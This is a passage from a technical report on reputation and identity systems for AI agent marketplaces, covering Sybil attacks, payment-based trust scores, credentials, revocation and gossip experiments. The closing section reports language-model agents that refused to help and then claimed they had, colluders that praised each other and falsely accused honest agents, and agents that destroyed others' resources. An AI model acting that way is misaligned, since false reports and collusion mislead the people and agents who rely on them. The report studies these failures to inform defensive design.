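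Shared records also let defectors vouch for one another. When each colluder claimed to have received 100 services from every other colluder it met, a simple tally of all reports failed at every network size. Max-flow scores kept cooperation going even with a third of the population colluding. When reports conflict, Feldman and colleagues have the evaluator believe the party closer to it in the network, which would stop Mal from inventing work for Jon. An accomplice that does real work and then vouches for cheats can still get around the score, but it must do all of that work itself.

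The simulations also let defectors take a new identity after every transaction. Cooperation collapsed when peers served every stranger. Refusing every stranger worked when peers shared records, because a newcomer could build a record by serving others. It failed when records were private, because reciprocating peers refused each other at their first meeting and never recovered.

Feldman and colleagues proposed serving strangers with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have recently provided divided by the number they have consumed. Each peer keeps only this ratio and treats it as the result of ten transactions. If the ratio is 1, meaning five services each way, one stranger that takes a file without giving anything lowers it to 5/6, and two more lower it to 0.60. With shared records, this policy performed as well as refusing all strangers until turnover became very high,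 and with private records it performed much better. In effect, the policy penalizes newcomers, but less so when there are few whitewashers.

Some peers built up a good record and then began to defect. When peers kept permanent records, one such defector prospered after 600 rounds, others copied it, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation survived when peers kept only recent history.

### BarterCast

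Meulpolder, Pouwelse and colleagues (2008), in *BarterCast*, brought max-flow scores to Tribler, an open-source file-sharing program. Each peer logs the data it exchanges with others and regularly sends out its figures for the ten peers that have uploaded the most to it. It passes on only its own experience. From these messages, peer i builds a map of the network and gives peer j the score

R = arctan[γ(f_ji − f_ij)] / (π/2).

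Here f_ji is the most data that could have flowed from j to i through recorded transfers, and f_ij is the same maximum from i to j. The constant γ sets how quickly the score approaches its limits of −1 and 1. Unlike Ida's score, this one falls when a peer consumes.

BarterCast also counts suppliers' claims, so lies can have some effect. In an example from Meulpolder and colleagues, two colluding peers each claim to have uploaded 1,000 units. The correct flow to the evaluator is 5, but the evaluator calculates 15 because it has received 15 from the last peer in the chain.

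Newcomers start with a score of zero. Under the proposed rule, peers serve anyone whose score is above a threshold somewhat below zero. Newcomers can therefore download at once, but a free-rider with a bad score can also return to zero by rejoining under a new identity, known as whitewashing.

Meulpolder and colleagues simulated a week of activity by 100 peers, based on logs from a private file-sharing community. Free-riders at first downloaded faster than peers that shared, but by the end of the week they downloaded at about half the sharers' speed. The scores were rough, since each peer saw only part of the network. Ranking peers by their average score placed 42 percent of them within ten places of the rank their actual behavior deserved.

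Making BarterCast work in real use proved harder, and two years later Delaviz, Andrade and Pouwelse (2010) were still working on the accuracy and coverage of its scores in *Improving Accuracy and Coverage in an Internet-Deployed Reputation Mechanism*. Otte (2016) wrote in *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* that Tribler had so far relied mostly on altruistic users. BarterCast's deployment therefore isn't evidence that its scores made people share.

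### What no accounting system can prevent

BarterCast is an accounting mechanism, a system that tallies work done against work consumed. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, proved that such a system can't stop Sybil attacks if it meets four conditions:

- Agents without any dealings don't affect other agents' scores.
- Two agents with the same pattern of dealings get the same score, whatever their names.
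- One good report from a trusted partner can lift an unknown agent above the score of a stranger.
- Lying about its dealings can't raise an agent's own score or lower a rival's.

The proof replaces a real agent with a fake one. Suppose Nia does some work for Mal, and Mal's truthful report of it persuades Ida to serve Nia. Mal then invents a Sybil identity and files the same report about it. Ida can't tell the Sybil from Nia, so she has to serve it too. Mal did no work for this, so Seuken and Parkes call the attack strongly beneficial, a term for attacks that require no work or whose return on the attacker's work grows without limit.

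Stannat and colleagues objected that Mal had to work for somebody before Ida would believe him. If his 3 units of work count against his gains, one Sybil identity that takes 3 units doesn't show an unlimited return. They restored the theorem by assuming that vouching for another Sybil identity doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Mal can then do the same 3 units of work and take 30 units through ten identities or 3,000 through a thousand.

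Max-flow scores meet that assumption. Cheng and Friedman could still call them Sybil-proof because they define the term by whether any one of an attacker's identities can get a higher score, whereas Stannat and colleagues add up what all of the identities receive.

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already revised their theorem to include the attacker's earlier work. All three versions require that names don't matter and that agents without dealings have no influence. They differ in the following assumptions:

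| | Seuken and Parkes, 2011 | Seuken and Parkes, 2014 | Stannat and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does earlier work count as a cost? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What can a trusted agent's reports do? | Raise one unknown agent's score | Get any number of newcomers served | Raise any number of scores without lowering the others |
| What about false reports? | Agents can't gain from them | Agents can't gain from them, even later | A separate mechanism deals with them |

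The two later versions point to the same weakness, that a trusted agent can vouch for any number of newcomers. The 2014 paper offers a mechanism that uses up trust, in which Ida reduces the trust she extends through Jon or Kim whenever she serves someone she knows only through that partner. Mal's Sybil identities could then take at most 13 units, the total that Jon and Kim have ever done for Ida. But Lea and Nia would also lose their scores until Jon or Kim did more work for Ida.

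Even then, an agent can still gain something from Sybil identities. Seuken and Parkes prove that some attack remains profitable if a trusted agent can get even one newcomer served and agents can't gain by misreporting. Ida could prevent it by deducting from Mal's own score whatever the agents he recommends consume, but that would also give honest agents a reason not to report good work.

Another remedy is to make Sybil identities share the trust that one of them would have received. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) does this by fixing the total trust each participant can give. Trust also shrinks with each step away from the evaluator. Participants lose a further part of their score if nearly every path to them runs through the same intermediary, which also penalizes honest people with only one connection. Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 50 Sybil identities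 on forum records of 2,057 participants in MakerDAO, an online organization. The rules capped the attacker's gain, and scores based on random walks, like EigenTrust's, held up better than max-flow scores.

Giving less weight to old feedback made these attacks more profitable, because the attacker could add new Sybil identities every week. But Feldman and colleagues had found that forgetting old records also protects a network against established peers that turn bad.

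### Payments in place of reports

Posting a rating costs a fraction of a cent, whereas paying someone else costs the full amount of the payment. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments as the links in a max-flow score for AI agents. The researchers, who work at the payments company Circle, collected records of 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains from March 23 to August 26, 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

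Anduin starts from a buyer's known providers, which are those the buyer has already paid. Other buyers who paid the same providers are the buyer's co-users, and any new provider that a co-user has paid is a candidate. Trust passes from the buyer to a known provider, then to a co-user, and then to the candidate.

Ramji and colleagues propose three scores. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The max-flow score is 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the total. The summed score lets each co-user draw on the full $4, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified score multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who paid the candidate and lets them share the resulting $8. The larger co-user can then contribute more than $4, which raises the score to 8.

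All three scores guarantee that if an attacker spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers, its own seller can score at most m, however many Sybil identities it uses. Those identities can pay the attacker's seller any amount and lose only the transaction fees, but to become co-users they have to pay a provider the attacker doesn't own.

The guarantee fails if the attacker controls a known provider, because the attacker's Sybil identities would then be paying their owner. Buying a known provider's pseudonym would be enough to gain that control, so pseudonym laundering defeats the score. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's seller, so it doesn't cover a seller that serves real customers well before it starts to cheat.

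Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one seller at a time. Once a Sybil identity has paid $100 to a known provider, it can vouch for a second and a third dishonest seller for a few fees, just as each of Mal's ten names could reuse the same two links. If buyers discover that the first seller is dishonest, the attacker can replace it almost for free until the original payments fall outside the period the score covers. The attacker's real cost may also be below m, since the known provider delivers something in return for the money.

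### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from data for the 90 days before June 21, 2026, and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They then worked out the cheapest way for an attacker to put its own seller at the top of every buyer's list. The table compares the three scores with a ranking by overall usage and with collaborative filtering, which counts how many co-users have paid a candidate.

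| Method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Share of the buyers' spending | Cost of a place in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $7,350 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $138 |
| Plain max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% | $2,420 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% | $1,420 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% | $1,661 |

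The amplified score reached 23.6 percent with the logarithm of the amounts paid, but the researchers calculated attack costs only for the weighting in the table. Buyers had an average of 381 candidates each, so a random guess would be right about 0.3 percent of the time. Plain max-flow did poorly because 78 percent of buyers had several candidates tied for the top score.

The amplified score is therefore about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. But the 20 percent figure applies to an attack on all 813 buyers together. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3 percent of that. A place in everyone's top five costs 4 percent of the buyers' combined spending, which matters if agents try several of the highest-ranked providers. Usage ranking looks safe only at the very top, since an attacker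 can buy a place in the top 25 for $310.

These measures show whether a score predicts the next payment, but not whether the service was good. A payment creates the same link whether or not the service worked, and Anduin has no way to record a complaint, so a seller that took 600 advance payments and delivered nothing would look like one with 600 satisfied customers. In 51 percent of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer paid only once, which could mean that it needed the service once or that it was disappointed. Buyers may also have picked their next provider from the same public directories as their co-users, and a score can predict those choices without identifying good sellers.

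Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider might better measure satisfaction, because a cheated buyer is less likely to return. This count also gave the best predictions, ranking the right provider first for 25.5 percent of buyers. An attacker has to wait as well as pay to fake such a record, and Ramji and colleagues did not try to estimate the cost of waiting.

The test covered few newcomers. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, and the 813 were the ones who tried a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid. A buyer that has made no payments gets no scores, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start from a curated list.

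### When links go missing

None of these studies tested an outage. Feldman and colleagues compared private with shared records but never removed the shared records during a run, and Nasrulin and colleagues assumed that every participant receives all reports. The effects of an outage on Ida's network are still easy to work out.

If the server that holds Kim's reports fails, Ida still knows that Kim has done 5 units of work for her, so Kim's own score doesn't change. But Ida can no longer see whom Kim has dealt with.

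| Seller | All reports readable | Kim's reports missing | Kim's and Jon's reports missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lea | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Nia | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mal | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of Mal's ten Sybil identities | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Nia now looks like a stranger and ranks below Mal and all his Sybil identities. Sellers with few customers are the first to lose their scores this way. If Ida knows only one of a seller's customers, the seller loses its whole score whenever that customer's reports are unreadable. Having several customers she knows helps only if their reports don't all become unreadable at the same time. Buyers with few dealings are just as exposed. If Ida had dealt only with Kim, she would have no scores left for anyone else.

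Missing links can lower a max-flow score but never raise it, so the outage doesn't increase Mal's score. But if Ida lowers her usual minimum score from 4 to 2 because so many scores have dropped, she lets in Mal and his ten Sybil identities but still not Nia.

Scores that subtract consumption, such as BarterCast's, lack even this protection. Suppose Ida has uploaded 5 units to Kim, and Kim has uploaded 10 to a free-rider who has given nothing back. The difference inside BarterCast's formula is −5 for the free-rider. If Kim's reports are lost, the difference becomes 0, so Ida treats the free-rider as a newcomer and serves him. MeritRank would make the opposite error and wrongly penalize Lea for relying on one intermediary, because every remaining path to Lea runs through Jon.

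In Anduin, the buyer's own payments are also the only links it can be sure to have. The buyer reads its co-users' payments from blockchains, usually through an access provider, so losing that provider could leave it with no candidates. A saved copy of those payments would prevent this.

The closest evidence on lost records is a comparison of shorter and longer payment histories for the same 813 buyers. With only the latest 30 days of payments, the amplified score ranked the right provider first for 24.7 percent of buyers, slightly more than with 90 days. With 15 days, the share fell to 12.9 percent, and for almost three buyers in ten the right provider was no longer among the candidates. Losing payments more than 30 days old therefore did little harm. But an outage may instead remove the newest payments, or all those on one blockchain, and the comparison doesn't cover either case.

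A buyer that can't reach other agents' records can still return to sellers it has used before. Peers in simulations by Feldman and colleagues similarly sought out past partners. The publisher's agent could do the same during an outage if one of its earlier sellers translates from Polish.

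## Tying each agent to an accountable principal

Mal's ten Sybil identities could all draw on the same two links because Ida couldn't tell that one person ran them. Reid and colleagues describe a similar scheme in an example they call "manufacturing a trusted counterparty." An agent's Sybil identities vouch for one another, and their praise persuades a buyer's agent and drowns out any genuine warning. Reid and colleagues propose tying every identity to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all trace back to the same principal.

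The buyer doesn't need the principal's name for this. It only needs to know whether two agents have the same principal.

### How a credential works

Identity binding, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define it in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, consists of authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Suppose a translator named Olga runs the translation seller. The process might go as follows:

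1. Olga proves who she is to an issuer, for example with a passport. The issuer signs a digital statement that she has passed the check and holds a certain key.
2. She creates a separate key for her agent and signs it with her own. She can do this for a hundred agents, and every signature leads back to her.
3. Before a deal, the agent sends both signed statements to the buyer.
4. The buyer verifies the signatures and expiry dates, checks for revocations, and asks the agent to sign a random number. A thief who has copied the statements but not the agent's private key fails this test.
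5. If someone steals the agent's key, Olga revokes her signature on it. If Olga lied to the issuer, the issuer revokes her credential, and all her agents lose their standing.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe an ID as an identifier plus attributes, such as safety certifications or a list of past incidents. They want it to withstand three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in an issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures protect against the first two. Having the agent sign a random number with its key only partly prevents the third, because the agent's owner can give that key to any other software.

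Their identifier refers to an instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. That helps an investigator, but a reputation that ended with each session would be useless to a buyer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on related questions. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that groups working on delegated access and software identity at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which they had not always distinguished clearly. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a job, because a service then has to decide which of the two it needs to identify.

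*AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. There is also no obvious issuer for agent credentials. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents but have no incentive to serve agents that people host themselves.

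### Three designs

A verified legal identity connects an agent to a person or company that a victim can sue. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that this is the only workable approach at present, because AI systems have no legal standing and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal. The name doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also give each principal a code that appears on all its agents, so buyers could see which agents share a principal without learning its name.

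A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires each issuer to give a person at most one, after a check that involves the physical world, such as appearing in person or presenting a passport. When Olga joins a marketplace, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential, without showing the credential itself. The marketplace knows her by a pseudonym that works only there. Even if the issuer and all the marketplaces pooled their data, they couldn't use the credential to connect her pseudonyms. The paper suggests that such credentials could link several agents to one unnamed principal.

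Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers relied on a single intermediary. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that none gains too much power. A marketplace that accepts five issuers therefore allows up to five names per person. Because a person's pseudonyms also differ between marketplaces, someone banned from one can join another with a clean record. A reputation registry could prevent this by having all marketplaces use the same pseudonym for each person, but the marketplaces could then track that person from one to another.

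An agent can post a deposit that an arbiter pays to the victims if the agent cheats. This requires no identity, but it also doesn't show which agents have the same owner. Extra identities cost less than the size of the deposit suggests, because an owner who isn't caught gets the money back. At 5 percent interest, locking up $100 for each of ten Sybil identities for a month costs about $4.20 in total. The owner pays nothing more if those identities only write glowing reviews that nobody can prove false.

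To deter theft, the deposit has to exceed what a seller can take before being stopped. For the seller that could collect 2,400 dollars from buyers using six-hour-old ratings, the deposit has to be more than 2,400 dollars, or more than 4,800 if the arbiter recognizes only half of all frauds. Adler and colleagues object that payment barriers, including deposits and entry fees, weigh most on the poor and don't stop the most profitable abuse.

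### Four difficult cases

| Case | Verified legal identity | Personhood credential | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rents out a credential | The lender risks a lawsuit | The lender risks a ban from one service | The lender risks the money |
| A cheat forms shell companies | Each may count as a new principal | Companies can't enroll | The arbiter already holds the money |
| An honest company runs 500 agents | Buyers see that they belong together | A person has to stand in for the company | The company needs 500 deposits |
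| An honest agent goes wrong after a model change | The principal may be liable | The principal may face suspension | The principal may lose the money |

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit how often people can use a credential. People would verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each. Limits would make credentials more expensive to rent. Five false ratings, which could outvote four honest ones, now cost about 1.4 cents on Base. If each needed its own credential, rented for 5 dollars, the five would cost 25 dollars. That might stop someone promoting 40-dollar translations but not someone preparing a large fraud. A personhood credential would probably be cheaper to rent than a legal identity, because the lender stays anonymous.

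Adler and colleagues propose expiry dates and regular re-authentication to limit credential theft and transfer. These measures work better against thieves than against holders who rent out their credentials, because those holders can re-authenticate whenever the renter asks. If stolen credentials are too easy to replace, people can collect several, but if they are too hard to replace, an honest person who loses a phone may lose access to essential services.

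Shell companies are a problem mainly for legal identities. A swindler who forms ten companies has ten genuine registrations, and an issuer can connect them only by finding out who owns each one, which it may not bother to do. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. Personhood credentials avoid the shell company problem because only people can hold them, but an honest company then has to rely on an employee's credential and could lose its record when that person leaves.

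A company can run many agents without causing problems if buyers can see that they belong together. Its 500 translation agents can trade with everyone else while the registry ignores the ratings they give one another. The credentials must identify the right principal, though. Otherwise, a platform such as Nookplot, which transferred thousands of ERC-8004 identities to separate addresses, would look like the owner of all its users' agents. If the translation company had to post a deposit of 2,400 dollars for each agent instead of linking them, it would tie up 1.2 million dollars. It could post a single deposit for all 500, but that would cover only a small part of the losses if they all cheated on the same day.

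The hardest case is a principal who has done nothing wrong. Suppose Olga's model provider installs a new model, and her agent starts leaving clauses out of contracts. Its 600 good reports describe how it worked with the old model. *IDs for AI Systems* would let an ID link to documentation for a specific version, and *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes binding the agent's code to its responsible user, so that others can see when the code is replaced. But if Olga rents the model, her code may stay the same when the provider changes the model, and buyers will learn of the problem only from complaints.

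Attaching those complaints to Olga gives her a reason to fix the agent or withdraw it. Under the scheme in *Personhood credentials*, a service can suspend principals who fail to address the harm their agents cause. A permanent ban would be harsher on her than on a swindler with rented credentials, since she has only her own. Revoking only the agent's key would stop the damage and let her keep her credential. It is unclear who would pay for the faulty contracts, because *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with an established liability framework for autonomous agents. A deposit would compensate the buyers, but unless the amount forfeited depended on intent, Olga would lose as much as a swindler.

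### Privacy and exclusion

Flanagan worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect a person's activities across contexts. An agent's instructions might reveal much more than a visit to an airline's website does, such as that its owner needs a flight that suits a medical condition and wants to attend a job interview without her employer finding out. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers would learn from leaked activity logs which agents are worth targeting.

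Owners can disclose less by using an intermediary or separate pseudonyms, but this only limits what the credential reveals. An owner who pays from the same cryptocurrency wallet on two marketplaces still links the two accounts, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary web tracking would continue.

Another reply is to ask for IDs only where the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues recommend them mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and want services to remain open to agents without them, perhaps at a slower rate. But people may find it hard to opt out of even a voluntary scheme. Adler and colleagues predict that agents with trustworthy principals will disclose who those principals are, so buyers will become suspicious of the rest. This would help buyers avoid cheats, but also put pressure on honest people with good reasons for staying anonymous.

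Some people can't get a credential. According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identity document, refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. They note that issuers don't have to be governments, and that services can require credentials only for additional features. They also estimate that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, some of whom might gain access to services through a personhood credential. A reputation system could reduce the harm by asking agents without credentials to pay dues, as newcomers do, instead of refusing them.

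### When nobody can check for revocations

A buyer that has saved the issuer's public key can verify a credential while the issuer is offline. But it can't tell whether the issuer has since revoked it, so it has to either fail open, accepting credentials that may be invalid, or fail closed, refusing valid ones.

Web browsers have faced the same choice, and browser engineers call fail-open "soft-fail" and fail-closed "hard-fail." A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority links the site's name to a public key. If someone steals the private key, the authority revokes the certificate. For years, browsers checked with the authority while connecting to see whether a certificate had been revoked, through a protocol called OCSP.

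In the ImperialViolet blog post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Queries often failed for innocent reasons, such as a hotel's Wi-Fi blocking them until the guest logged in. With hard-fail, anyone who took down an authority's server would also have cut off many websites. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for a new certificate system, notes that hard-fail requires redundant servers that are almost always available.

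But soft-fail gave users little protection. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash." Someone impersonating a website has to intercept the user's traffic, and can usually block the revocation query too.

Soft-fail checks work somewhat better for agents. A swindler with a stolen agent credential can send an offer without intercepting any traffic, and so may have no control over the buyer's connection. Langley's 2014 post makes an exception for a similar case, signed programs that arrive by email, where a soft-fail check still makes an attack harder. Soft-fail checks would therefore catch many stolen agent credentials when there is no outage. A swindler could still wait for an outage or cause one by flooding the issuer's server.

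*Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a measurement in which 1.29 percent of certificates had been revoked, excluding mass revocations. At that rate, a hard-fail rule, which rejects any certificate whose status can't be checked, would reject more than 75 valid certificates for every revoked one during an outage. The share of revoked credentials would probably be higher among agents making offers, because outages attract cheats.

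Real outages have caused trouble in less obvious ways:

- On November 12, 2020, Apple (2020) reported reduced availability of its OCSP service. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects complaints from users whose programs froze as they opened. Blocking the connection to Apple's server solved the problem, so a slow server did more harm than an unreachable one. A buyer's software needs a time limit as well as a rule for missing answers.
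- When Google's OCSP service failed, agwa.name's *Google OCSP is down* expected nearly all programs to ignore the failure, but thought that some devices probably used hard-fail and refused valid connections.
- After an outage at the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, a reply on its forum, *OCSP server returns unauthorized status*, explained that websites could have survived about three and a half days on saved answers. But Apache, a widely used web server program, discarded them after an hour.

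The authority also learned from the queries which websites people visited. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt shut down its service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. An issuer that answered such queries for agents would learn who was considering a deal with whom.

Browsers increasingly rely on revocation lists that they download in advance. To hide a revocation, an attacker then has to block every update from that moment on, not just one query. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Chrome's list covers only about 1 percent of revocations, while Firefox's covers all four million, is updated every 12 hours, and requires about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. A buyer's agent could store a similar list with its saved ratings.

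Short-lived certificates make most revocation unnecessary, because the authority can stop renewing them. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) reports that in August 2023 the industry's standards forum voted to allow them, make OCSP optional and require revocation lists. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes certificates that last 160 hours. Let's Encrypt's default is still 90 days, but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* announces a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

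When credentials are short-lived, the buyer no longer depends on the issuer during a deal, but the seller depends on it for renewals. The table shows this report's own calculations for agents that renew halfway through a credential's life. The last column assumes that a thief steals a newly renewed credential and collects ten $40 payments an hour until it expires.

| Credential lifetime | Longest issuer outage that shuts out nobody | Most a thief could collect |
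|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $400 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | $9,600 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | $64,000 |
| 45 days | 22.5 days | $432,000 |

A 14.5-hour outage like the one at AWS would shut out some honest agents with 24-hour credentials but none with 160-hour ones. A 160-hour credential with a downloaded revocation list would still work through that outage, and the list would stop most thieves well before the credential expired. Personhood credentials rely more on expiry, because short lifetimes reduce the information an issuer has to keep about holders to revoke their credentials.

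Deposits don't need a revocation list, but a buyer must know the money is still there. If the blockchain that holds a deposit halts, nobody can withdraw it, so the last reading stays correct. If only the buyer's access provider fails, the owner can withdraw the deposit without the buyer noticing. If withdrawals had a one-week waiting period, a buyer that had seen none pending the day before would know that the owner couldn't have withdrawn the money since, although the arbiter might have paid it to someone else.

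## Language-model agents that police one another by gossip

Registries, scores and credentials only give a buyer information. Enforcement also needs agents that report cheats and refuse to deal with them, and most of the models so far assume that agents will do both. When language models make the decisions, researchers can run the game and count how often agents do.

### The ALIGN experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory of the donation game on ALIGN, a system of gossiping agents that they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In each encounter, an actor decides whether to help. A witness, which in the donation game is the recipient, sees the decision and writes a public message of fewer than 150 words. The witness chooses one of five tones for the message: praise, a neutral account, mockery, complaint (mild disappointment) or criticism (harsh condemnation). All other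 agents are the audience and learn of the decision only from this message.

Before it acts, an agent reads the whole log of messages, its own past encounters and the notes it has written to itself. Its instructions are to maximize only its own payoff, with no request to cooperate. The agent is also told that the recipient will publish a message that may affect how others treat the agent, so it doesn't have to discover for itself that gossip matters.

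Nine agents play the donation game over 36 encounters. Each pair meets once, and each agent is the donor four times. A donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, and a payoff in the next round is worth 99 percent of one now. The agents believe that the game never ends. Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often donors helped, including in three variants discussed below.

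| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, and donors also report | 0/1 signals, no agreed meaning | 0/1 signals, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
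| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |

Gossip raised the average rate at which donors helped, across models, from about 6 to 86 percent. Some of the results varied widely between runs. Qwen's 69 percent has a standard error of 24 points over five runs, so donors must have helped almost always in some runs and hardly ever in others.

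Agents could also help often out of plain generosity, so Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the incentives. When the agents knew that the game would end after 36 encounters, the four models the researchers class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) helped at most 2 percent of the time even with gossip, as the theory predicts for selfish players. GPT-4o mini still helped 96 percent of the time. The researchers also reduced the value of the next round's payoff to 10 percent, below the 20 percent that cooperation requires with these payoffs. DeepSeek's reasoning model then never helped, while GPT-4o mini always did. GPT-4o mini's cooperation is therefore poor evidence that gossip enforces helping, but DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini responded to incentives much as the theory predicts.

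The results also depend on the game. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save money by supplying low-quality goods. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent. With o4-mini, sellers supplied high-quality goods 82 percent of the time without reviews. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

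In the variants with 0/1 signals, the witness could send only a single digit. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the digit, o4-mini's rate of helping fell to 20 percent, but it was 99 percent once they knew that 1 meant approval. Much of the benefit of ordinary language may therefore come from agents already agreeing on what praise and blame mean. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned human assumptions about reputation and punishment in training.

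### Cheats, colluders and liars

Zhu and colleagues next added a greedy agent that never helped and never gossiped. Other agents helped it less the more often they had met it, and most messages about it were negative. In another test, two colluders never helped anyone, praised each other and accused honest agents of cheating. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the accusations with their own experience. But two colluders are a small minority in a group this size, and the test doesn't show what ten would do.

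Agents were less willing to condemn a defector than these results suggest. In a related five-agent prisoner's dilemma, only 43 percent of the reasoning models' messages about a defection were negative, as were 38 percent of the chat models'. Some messages were false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped.

Letting donors describe their own conduct did more damage. Recipients still published their reports, but a donor could now contradict them. Cooperation fell from 94 to 15 percent with LLaMA, from 73 to 22 percent with Kimi-K2 and from 69 percent to zero with Qwen. Donors using these models often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but one additional source of false reports sharply reduced cooperation with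 three of the eight. A Sybil identity would be another such source, and a reader could not tell that it belonged to the donor.

None of these attackers could change its name. A whitewasher would probably have done well at first, since agents using DeepSeek's reasoning model helped in every encounter, even the earliest, when nobody had a record. It is unclear whether they would be as generous to an unknown name late in the game, when every other agent had a record.

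ALIGN's public channel also delivers every message to every agent without loss or delay. Zhu and colleagues point out that in a large population, the whole log would not fit into every prompt. They suggest storing it outside the agents and retrieving only the messages about the current partner. Each decision would then depend on a lookup that could fail.

### Who sees what in other experiments

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), gave agents much less information. Groups of 12 agents played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing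 their own.

Over ten such generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous in three of five runs, while GPT-4o agents became less so. In those three Claude runs, agents gave away at least 50 percent of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Selection may not explain the growth, because new agents might simply have rewritten the strategies to be more generous. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that their design can't exclude it.

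Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Gemini agents did this in 14 percent of encounters and impoverished the whole group, while Claude agents did it in 0.06 percent and ended up richer than they did without the option. Willingness to punish therefore does not guarantee cooperation.

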